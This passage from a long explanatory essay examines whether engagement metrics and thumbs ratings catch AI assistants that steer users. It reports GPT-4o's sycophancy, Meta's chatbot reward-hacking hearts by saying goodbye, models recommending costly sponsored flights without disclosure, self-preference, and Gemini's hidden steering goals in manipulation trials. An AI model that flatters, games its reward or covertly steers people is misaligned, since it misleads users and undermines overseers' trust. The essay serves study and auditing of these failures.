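Companies treat continued use as one sign of satisfaction, and here it rose while people's opinions moved to the right. A company that used this measure to choose between the two feeds would choose the one that changed opinions. Party loyalty and hostility between supporters of the two parties did not change detectably.

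The experiment's main outcomes did not include awareness of the slant or satisfaction with the feed, so it can't show how many users noticed. Participants knew which feed they were using but may not have known which way the algorithm leaned. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and few people would spot a difference of two or three posts in a hundred while scrolling. They might more easily have noticed the drop in posts from news organisations, from 27% to 11%.

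Gauthier and colleagues measured wellbeing and found no significant effect, though their estimate is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation. A wellbeing measure can also miss changes in opinion, because people can change their minds about Ukraine without becoming more or less satisfied with their lives.

The experiment supports the claim that a feed can influence people's politics without reducing how much they use it. It doesn't show that people used X more because of the influence. The algorithmic feed also had more entertainment, and its posts had nearly five times as many likes on average, either of which could explain the extra use. The opinion changes appeared to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If that pattern is real, the feed mostly changed the views of people who were already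 open to its message and had little reason to object.

Some of this movement may have been ordinary persuasion, since a conservative post can contain a good argument. But X's algorithm doesn't select posts for the quality of their evidence, so the feed's overall direction fits the definition of steering even if some posts don't.

#### Why switching the algorithm off showed nothing

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their political views. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also found no effect on political attitudes from switching the algorithm off.

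Part of Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people start following some of the conservative activists the algorithm shows them, and still see posts from those accounts in the chronological feed when the algorithm is off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those randomly assigned to switch to the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds containing 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those assigned to stay. This may not fully explain why switching the algorithm on changed opinions and switching it off didn't. The experiment tested the two switches on people who had chosen different feeds beforehand, and these groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much control they want over what they see.

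Companies that test a feature by removing it from existing users may miss its lasting effects. If an assistant has already convinced someone that brand A is the best, removing its bias for a month may not change what that person buys or how they rate the assistant. The company could wrongly conclude that the bias had no effect. A better test would start with people who haven't used the biased version.

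### When a long-run measure catches poor quality

The best case for long-run behaviour as a safeguard comes from advertising on Google's search engine. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied whether people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones. A short A/B test can't answer this, because adding advertisements to a page usually increases clicks immediately and so looks like a success.

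The researchers ran the experiment in two stages. Two randomly chosen groups first saw different advertisements for weeks or months, and then both saw the same ones. If one group now clicked less often, the current advertisements couldn't be the reason, so the difference had to come from what people had learned earlier.

They found that users learned from experience. Those who had seen irrelevant advertisements or clicked through to poor websites became less likely to click on any advertisement, while good experiences made users more likely to click. Google used the results to give quality more weight when choosing advertisements and to halve the number it showed in mobile search.

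In an invented example, a company adds poor advertisements, and clicks rise by 5% in a two-week test. After six months, users have become 8% less willing to click. Total clicks are then 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of their original level, a loss of 3.4%. The company would have adopted the change after the two-week test, although a six-month test would have shown the loss.

This is evidence against a sweeping version of the thesis. Repeated bad experiences changed users' behaviour, and the company could measure the change without users having to complain or even notice it. If people who use AI assistants learn in the same way, some steering could lower retention even if users would never mention it in a survey.

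The method worked because people experienced the poor quality themselves. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for cheap flights and lands on a page about luggage knows immediately that the click was a waste of time. People also search often enough to learn from these disappointments. The laptop buyer doesn't notice the steering and doesn't buy laptops often enough to learn from experience, so extending the test from two weeks to six months wouldn't help.

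Frequent users notice a problem only if it disappoints them. People on X saw the posts, but a post that changes someone's opinion doesn't feel like a faulty product. Over seven weeks, their opinions changed and they used the platform more.

Even when users learn, the company that steered them may bear only part of the loss. Google's users became less willing to click on any advertisements, including good ones from other businesses. Google could measure the whole loss because it ran the entire search page. A single shop whose assistant pushes overpriced laptops might make customers warier of every shopping assistant, and other shops might lose most of the sales. The first shop's retention figures would then show only a small part of the damage.

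Researchers can also use the two-stage design to detect influence that causes no dissatisfaction, if they measure more than use. Gauthier and colleagues did something similar when they compared people's chronological feeds after the experiment and found a lasting change in whom people followed. A shop could give former users of two assistants the same unbiased product list and check whether one group still favours brand A. Retention alone would not reveal that preference if both groups returned equally often.

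## Thumbs ratings and engagement data from deployed assistants

Companies that run AI assistants can study their users on the same scale that Google studied its searchers, and a few have published what happened when they trained on thumbs, hearts or similar signals. These users are real, unlike the simulated customers in most of the training experiments. But a company rarely knows what its users would have believed or chosen without the assistant, so its data are much better evidence of what people liked than of whether the assistant steered them.

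### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained a week later that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

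Adding predicted thumbs ratings to the training signal can favour a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but the flattering answer scores higher overall once thumbs make up more than about 29% of the total weight. If each signal gives an honest answer and a steered answer the same score, no weighting will penalise the steered one.

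OpenAI's account gives no weights. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings. He thinks this model was probably too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning raises whichever reward is easiest to raise. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person asks the question and judges the answer. This fits the Chatbot Arena data described earlier, where people who asked their own questions often rewarded agreement more than recruited annotators did.

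OpenAI's automatic tests before the release generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. So return visits also failed to expose the problem, at least over the length of an A/B test.

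The two accounts differ on how clearly staff warned against the release. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and created a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh its testers' unease against good numbers, and it decided to release the model.

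OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began immediately. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

#### A fault that users could see

One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. The user already knew what an honest answer would be, so the flattery was easy to recognise. A single question like this could not expose a hidden preference for one laptop brand, because that brand may be a reasonable recommendation in any one conversation.

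The update is therefore good evidence that ratings can favour flattery. It is only indirect evidence about steering that users miss, because users can enjoy flattery but get no similar enjoyment from a hidden brand preference.

Test users may have approved of what angered the public because OpenAI's most vocal users have different tastes from the average user. Or people may enjoy one flattering answer but object once a hundred screenshots show them that ChatGPT flatters everyone. Someone who clicks thumbs-up sees only their own conversation, so they can't see that pattern.

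The number of complaints also depends on the number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, mentions 500 million weekly users. If one user in 100,000 complained publicly, a full release would produce 5,000 complaints, while a test on 50,000 people would probably produce one or none.

The complaints also removed only the most blatant flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was itself sycophantic, though more mildly. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Customers' anger at aggressive dark patterns can similarly leave a company still using mild ones.

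Over that spring and summer, some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day while it confirmed their delusions. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis, but they do show a problem with using retention to measure satisfaction, because a company that did so would have counted someone who came back for hours every day among its most satisfied users.

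### What OpenAI did with user signals afterwards

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback because it wanted to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. It still looked at whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. After the rollback, OpenAI had also committed to blocking a launch over concerns about the model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. That commitment matters for steering because it lets someone other than the user object.

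Commercial pressure worked in the opposite direction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

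The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* describes another memo, in which Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback. The newspaper reports that training on such feedback had significantly increased the number of daily users shown on OpenAI's internal dashboards, and that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects.

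A blog post by ziyunli quotes more of the article. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their preferences. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. So users' choices seem to have made the model more popular but not much more capable, at least in those subjects. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

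Lambert, however, writes that increasing retention isn't remotely on the minds of the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies. He may be right about them, but the people who choose which version to release can have different goals and may still create pressure to increase retention.

OpenAI said it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and some users protested. Fortune (2026) reports that about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day, and that many of the protesters disliked the colder personality of GPT-5.2. Their satisfaction with GPT-4o would count against retiring it. But OpenAI can't tell from a low rating of the new model whether these people miss good advice, a pleasant manner or being told they are right.

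### What hearts rewarded at Meta

Han and colleagues published more detail about Meta's assistant than OpenAI did about ChatGPT. The table compares the two versions they trained with the Love score to a baseline trained without it.

| Version | Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
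| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A company that looked only at hearts would release the aggressive version, although the annotators' reward model scored it least helpful. That version received 280 extra hearts per million messages.

The model got some of its hearts by learning to say goodbye. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version of the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still typing. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without giving better answers.

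But the goodbyes probably account for little of the increase. The share of messages containing "bye" was only about 2 percentage points higher in the aggressive version than in the baseline. If each of these extra messages was twice as likely to get a heart as the message it replaced, hearts would rise by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. For the rest, Han and colleagues point to a more cheerful tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and response length barely changed.

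Researchers can count a word like "bye", but a slant in the advice is harder to find because they would have to know which product or opinion to look for. Han and colleagues say that reading samples does not scale and misses finer changes in behaviour. They add that a reward defined by users is especially hard to interpret, since no researcher decided what it should measure.

The Love model also scored some appropriate refusals too low, because people rarely leave a heart when an assistant declines a request. Han and colleagues had little success filtering these cases out of the training data and relied on the separate safety score to compensate. An honest laptop assistant could similarly get low scores for telling a buyer that nothing under $900 will do what they want.

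Despite these faults, the Love model predicted users' reactions very well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier models, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how often real users had left hearts. They propose using the score to stop releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks on matters such as helpfulness and accuracy. Those other checks are essential because a company that can accurately predict what people like can select for it faster and more cheaply, and accurate predictions don't show whether users like the answers for good reasons.

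### Why Meta did not train directly on predicted thumbs

Another team at Meta, Nie and colleagues, was more cautious about user signals. They built chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They describe the development of such models as largely opaque, which makes their own report unusually informative. They trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the person would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but judged these predictors unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

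One reason was the timing of clicks. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and clicked thumbs-up on the final answer, so the thumbs predictor favoured long answers over questions. An assistant that first asks a laptop buyer about their budget might get no click for the question, while one that recommends a laptop immediately might get a thumbs-up. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

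The predictors could also rely on shortcuts. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied a lot between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a predictor could be accurate by identifying the activity without evaluating the response. The predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, which could hide steering. If an assistant gives nine good answers and then a steered recommendation, the predictor may give the recommendation a high score because the user was already happy.

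Nie and colleagues therefore used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They kept the predicted thumbs-up and predicted chance of continuing as extra scores for choosing which responses to train on.

#### Version 12

Version 12 of the chatbot gave further reason for caution. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's responses to the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from ordinary users, which looked like a great success, but only 43.7% on conversations from Meta's internal testers.

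In the usual week-long A/B test, the regularity of users' engagement hardly changed (+0.05%), but the amount per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model to produce responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably. The share of responses with emoji had also jumped around this time. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

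Here, live engagement data revealed a failure in a version that the reward model had scored highly. People apparently found the new version less interesting and talked to it less. This counts in favour of user data and agrees with Google's experience that people react to poor quality when they encounter it themselves.

But the team also wanted to increase engagement, and seven of the eight publicly released versions did. Version 11 alone raised engagement per active user by 18.2%. The team tracked twelve characteristics from version to version, including needless refusals, emoji and a preachy tone, but none of them measures whether a character changed what people believed or chose. A character that made its users dependent on it would look like a success in these figures.

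A smaller experiment by Nie and colleagues bears on whether a behaviour can spread when the reward ignores it. They removed all emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't favour emoji directly. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. They explain that the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation and that training amplified this habit.

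In the idealised theory of Shapira and colleagues, a behaviour unrelated to the reward stays as common as it was before training. The emoji result suggests that real training may change how common such behaviours are. But emoji may have spread because they accompanied cheerful wording that would have scored well without them, so the result isn't a clean counterexample. The same could happen with steering. If enthusiastic recommendations score well, and the model is most enthusiastic about brand A, training could make it favour brand A more often without rewarding that preference itself.

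### Half a million rated conversations with Claude

The Meta studies measured what people liked but not whether it was bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Who's in Charge?*, which compared ratings with signs of harm in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

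They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. A single conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation will have such an effect. It takes three forms:

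- The assistant may distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- The user may hand over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user may hand over personal decisions and actions, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share among all rated interactions.

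| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with all rated interactions |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs | Higher |
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements | Higher |
| Moderate or severe potential for distorted actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that were not their own | Much lower |
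| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The last three rows matter most for undetected steering. People who sent a message written by Claude and regretted it wrote things like "it wasn't me", and conversations of this kind got poor ratings. People who adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it, and their conversations got good ratings. The break-even condition predicts this difference in ratings when the detection rate is high in the first group, who recognised the harm, and low in the second, who mostly didn't.

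But the method itself partly produces this split. The researchers identified many of the harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and users who regret taking the assistant's advice are likely to click thumbs-down. They identified false beliefs partly from statements such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who write that are likely to click thumbs-up. A user who acted against their values without realising it would not appear in the low-rated groups. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to identify the harm from evidence outside the conversation and then look at the rating.

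In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and signs of actions against the user's values in 0.018%. If rated conversations have a similar mix, training on thumbs ratings would penalise the rarer of these harms and reward the more common one.

#### How much the ratings can show

The higher share of thumbs-up doesn't prove that users rewarded the influence. Nobody randomly assigned users to a version of Claude that validated them or one that didn't, so we can't know how they would have rated a more careful answer. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so someone may have liked the first nine answers and barely noticed the tenth, where the assistant confirmed a delusion.

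Users also choose whether to rate. Suppose that 80% of users are pleased in both ordinary and deeply personal conversations, and that 2% of pleased users click thumbs-up. If 6% of displeased users click thumbs-down after an ordinary conversation, 57% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. If only 3% of displeased users click thumbs-down after a personal conversation, perhaps because they are upset and leave, 73% will be thumbs-up. The personal conversations will look more popular, although users were equally satisfied with both.

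Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the result isn't merely due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships. But conversations about the same subject can differ in warmth, length and the kind of person who starts them.

The classification adds uncertainty as well. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. But a one-level error can still change whether a conversation counts, because the cutoff is between mild and moderate.

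Many of the users had also asked for the influence. When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was most often by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by making things up. People who let Claude make moral judgements for them had nearly always asked it to, with questions such as "am I wrong". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. The study is therefore mostly about sycophancy and delegation, and it includes no group of users steered by an outside sponsor.

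The people who adopted false beliefs are the most relevant group for steering. They may have wanted agreement, but they presumably didn't want to be wrong. They knew Claude agreed with them but apparently didn't realize it was misleading them.

Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Training on ratings could explain this, but it is also possible that more vulnerable people started to leave ratings, or that people became more willing to discuss personal matters. A shift towards riskier subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause.

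### What a standard reward model selects

Raw thumbs ratings are only one input to training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models gave higher scores to what users seemed to prefer. Anthropic calls this model a preference model and trained it for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

The researchers first had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over the user's judgement, for instance by asking it what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw out such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged which answers supported disempowerment. Finally, the researchers applied best-of-N selection to groups of up to 32 answers. Selecting from larger groups more strongly favours answers that the reward model scores highly.

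For comparison, they included one artificial selector that avoided disempowering answers whenever possible and another that always chose them. Suppose half of all possible answers to a question are disempowering. A selector that ignores this will pick a disempowering answer half the time, however many answers it chooses from. A selector that avoids them will pick one only when every answer is disempowering, which happens a quarter of the time with two answers and almost never with 32.

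Selecting answers with Anthropic's standard reward model had much the same effect as selecting them without regard to disempowerment. As the number of answers grew, the share of disempowering ones did not change substantially, which is what Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts when a behaviour is unrelated to the reward. The model did not show the strong preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs data would suggest. On these prompts, the evidence supports only the claim that the reward fails to penalise such answers, not the stronger claim that it favours them.

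The reward model sometimes preferred a disempowering answer to an available alternative, and it may have done the reverse about as often, which would leave the average unchanged. The judge also sometimes classified two answers with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Such errors would make a real preference harder to detect. The prompts were artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how the reward model treats ordinary conversations.

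Sharma and colleagues suggest training reward models to score empowerment explicitly. Such a model could learn to recognise when an assistant takes over a user's decision, which is visible in the text, but not when the assistant leaves a cheaper laptop out of its recommendations.

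## Outcome trials and audits that do not rely on users noticing

To find an omission that neither the buyer nor a reward model can detect, a developer needs a measurement that depends on the advice and not on the user's opinion of it. The developer can record what happens to people after they get the advice, or ask the assistant the same question many times while changing who profits from the answer.

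### Following people after the advice

An outcome trial randomly assigns people to different assistants and later checks what they did and how they fared. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants answered a second round of questions.

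Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed it even when an automatic grader rated the stakes as high.

When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group. A company that surveyed only people who had followed its personal advice would miss this and conclude that the advice was working. The researchers also combined several questionnaires into a single well-being score. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, there was no detectable difference (−0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

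The trial did not test steering. GPT-4o had no hidden goal, and a filter replaced replies that looked harmful. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we don't know whether the advice was better than none, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of what they did. But the trial shows why a control group matters, since the favourable opinions of people who followed the advice would have suggested a benefit that the researchers did not find when they compared the groups.

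A general well-being score would also be too insensitive for the laptop case, because overpaying by $150 hardly changes how someone feels three weeks later. A trial should measure something closer to the harm, such as how much more each buyer paid than the cheapest suitable laptop would have cost. Suppose steering makes 30% of buyers overpay by $150, so the average overpayment rises by $45. If overpayments have a standard deviation of $200, the sample-size formula used earlier gives about 310 buyers per group. Unlike a hindsight rating, this measure doesn't require buyers to notice anything or give a rating.

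Outcome trials only work if people agree in advance on what counts as a benefit. Price is a fair way to compare two laptops that do the same work. But someone who leaves a job on an assistant's advice may end up poorer and happier, and people could disagree about whether the advice helped.

Outcome trials are also slow and take a lot of work. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. Participants logged their meals every day, used the chatbot at least five times a week and filled in a weekly questionnaire. During the trial, the chatbot temporarily lost access to the meal data, and the researchers had to retrain one of its models. A company that updates its assistant every month would often get the results after it had replaced the version it tested.

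### Changing only who benefits

A consistency audit is much faster than an outcome trial because it needs no users. The auditor asks an assistant the same question many times and changes only who benefits from the recommendation. For our laptop shop, half the runs could include a hidden note that the shop earns a commission on brand A, and the other half a note that it earns one on brand B. If the assistant's advice depends only on the buyer's needs, it will recommend brand A equally often in both versions.

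Suppose an assistant recommends brand A 54% of the time when A pays the commission and 46% of the time when B does. A buyer sees only one answer. If they initially thought either brand was equally likely to be paying, a recommendation of A should raise their estimate that A is paying from 50% to only 54%. Even a rational, suspicious buyer therefore learns almost nothing about who is paying. An auditor with about 610 answers under each commission arrangement has an 80% chance of detecting the tilt. Among a million buyers, about 80,000 recommendations would depend on who was paying.

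Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used this method to look for a bias that no sponsor had requested. GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself by name when researchers reached it through the API, the interface that software developers use, so they could tell it that it was ChatGPT or a competitor. They asked it to evaluate a marketing job candidate whose profile praised one AI model and dismissed another. The table gives the average evaluation on a seven-point scale.

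| Identity given to GPT-4o | Candidate who praised GPT | Candidate who praised Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| Gemini | 5.05 | 5.12 |

An executive who asks once sees a score of about five out of seven and has no reason to suspect anything. The researchers collected 240 answers for each combination, more than they needed for the first row. The effect size they report implies that the scores from repeated answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.24 points, so 28 answers per version would usually be enough to detect a gap of 0.18. If the scores varied as much as the human ratings in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 1, detecting the same gap would take about 460 answers per version. Asking a model the same question many times takes little effort, and its answers often vary less than people's opinions.

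In twelve tests covering job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the answers favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated half of the tests with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, the overall figure fell only to 64.9%.

### What audits of commercial and political bias have found

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but didn't require it to. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper unsponsored one. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and customer type. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so an airline's reputation can't explain the results.

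Eighteen of the 23 models tested recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose details suggested wealth and 49% of those whose details suggested hardship. An audit can therefore reveal which customers an assistant targets, which one customer's rating can't. GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus did not in 98%. Newer models may behave differently.

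*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed every model's preference for sponsored products. The request didn't help when the sponsored products would harm the user. An audit can therefore test remedies as well as find problems, though a user who suspects nothing has little reason to make the request.

Other audits swap the brand name instead of the sponsor. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave a model ten skincare products that were identical except for their brand names, one real and nine invented. Random choice would have picked the real brand 10% of the time, but the model recommended it in all 670 valid trials. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found a similar advantage when they replaced the brand on a product page with an invented one and kept the rest of the content the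 same. They also collected 19,200 AI search engine answers to Italian shopping questions, which cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

These results show a tilt but do not establish that it is steering. A well-known name can be evidence of quality control, and a careful friend might also choose the brand they had heard of. The sponsored flights are a clearer case of steering because a commission is not evidence that a flight is good for the customer.

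*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) traced where some brand preferences come from. Across 102 models, the most common answer was Dell when Parikh asked for the name of a laptop brand, Lenovo when he asked for a recommendation, and Apple when he then asked which one the model would pick. He also examined three open models at each stage of training. The stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better moved its choices towards the favoured brands by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet in one set of 260,000 training pairs, he found only three requests for advice where the preferred answer named the favoured brand.

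An AI judge had picked half of the preferred answers in that data, and the other half came from the stronger of two models. Because users had chosen none of them, the shift is little evidence about users' ratings. But it shows why auditors have to test the finished model, because someone reading the data for brand bias would have found almost nothing. Parikh's audit also found that Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92% of answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models, but that companies' models did not favour their other products. Google's models, for example, recommended Chrome and Google's search engine less often than other models did.

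Political audits are harder to interpret. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans when given the prompts from earlier audits. But part of this tilt came from the models inferring who was asking and tailoring their answers to what that person would want to hear. An auditor who never varies the apparent user can mistake this tailoring for a fixed political slant.

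### What an audit can miss

Auditors usually test models through the API, where behaviour can differ from what customers see. Lehr and colleagues found that on ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 90% to 98% of items on a word-association test. Through the API, it did so in 51% to 53% of items, roughly chance, until they told the model what it was. An auditor who used only the API and did not tell the model what it was would have reported no bias. A retailer's hidden instructions could also be missing from an API test unless the retailer or the model's developer cooperates.

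Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, submitted 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through each one's website and API almost simultaneously. On average, the website and the API shared only 12% of their cited domains for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a question. They add that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers rights to data.

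Because answers vary, an audit with few repeats can miss even a large tilt. In simulations in *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), five repeats per version detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 repeats. Żatuchin works with a company that sells such audits and had to correct an earlier version of the paper that used synthetic data by mistake, so these numbers warrant some caution.

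The most serious limit is that an audit finds only the tilt it tests for. Swapping the commission between brands A and B won't reveal a preference for brand C, or for expensive laptops in general. To check every pair among 20 brands on just one laptop question, the auditor would need 190 comparisons and, at 610 answers per version, about 232,000 answers. Even with an unbiased assistant, about ten of those comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

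### Measuring what people do after a manipulative conversation

An audit can show that a model's advice shifts, but developers have to test the model on people to find out whether they follow it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Others read cards that also favoured one option.

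The researchers recorded people's opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, then offered them chances to act. Participants believed their own bonus payments were at stake and learned the truth in a debriefing.

| Subject | Action offered | Money at stake | Effect of the chatbot compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Signing a petition | Donating part of a bonus to a campaign group | More changed opinions and signatures; no detectable change in donations |
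| Finance | Consulting a financial adviser | Investing part of a bonus in the chosen strategy | More changed opinions and investments; no detectable change in requests for an adviser |
| Health | Consulting a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement | Mixed effects on opinions; no detectable change in either action |

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to biased information. The chatbot's measured effect would probably have been larger if the cards had been balanced.

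A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when its instructions told it to use them, and in 8.8% when it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive. Yet the researchers did not detect a difference between the two versions in how often people changed their opinions on policy or signed petitions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A developer who only counted tactics would rate the second version as much safer, although it may influence people just as well. The count would also miss the laptop assistant, because leaving out a cheaper option wasn't among the eight tactics.

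People's opinions of advice can also overstate its influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

Experiments like Google DeepMind's are expensive, and their results don't transfer well. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in nearly every comparison. The stakes also have to stay low, because it would be unethical for researchers to knowingly steer people into a ruinous mortgage.

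### What users know that other tests miss

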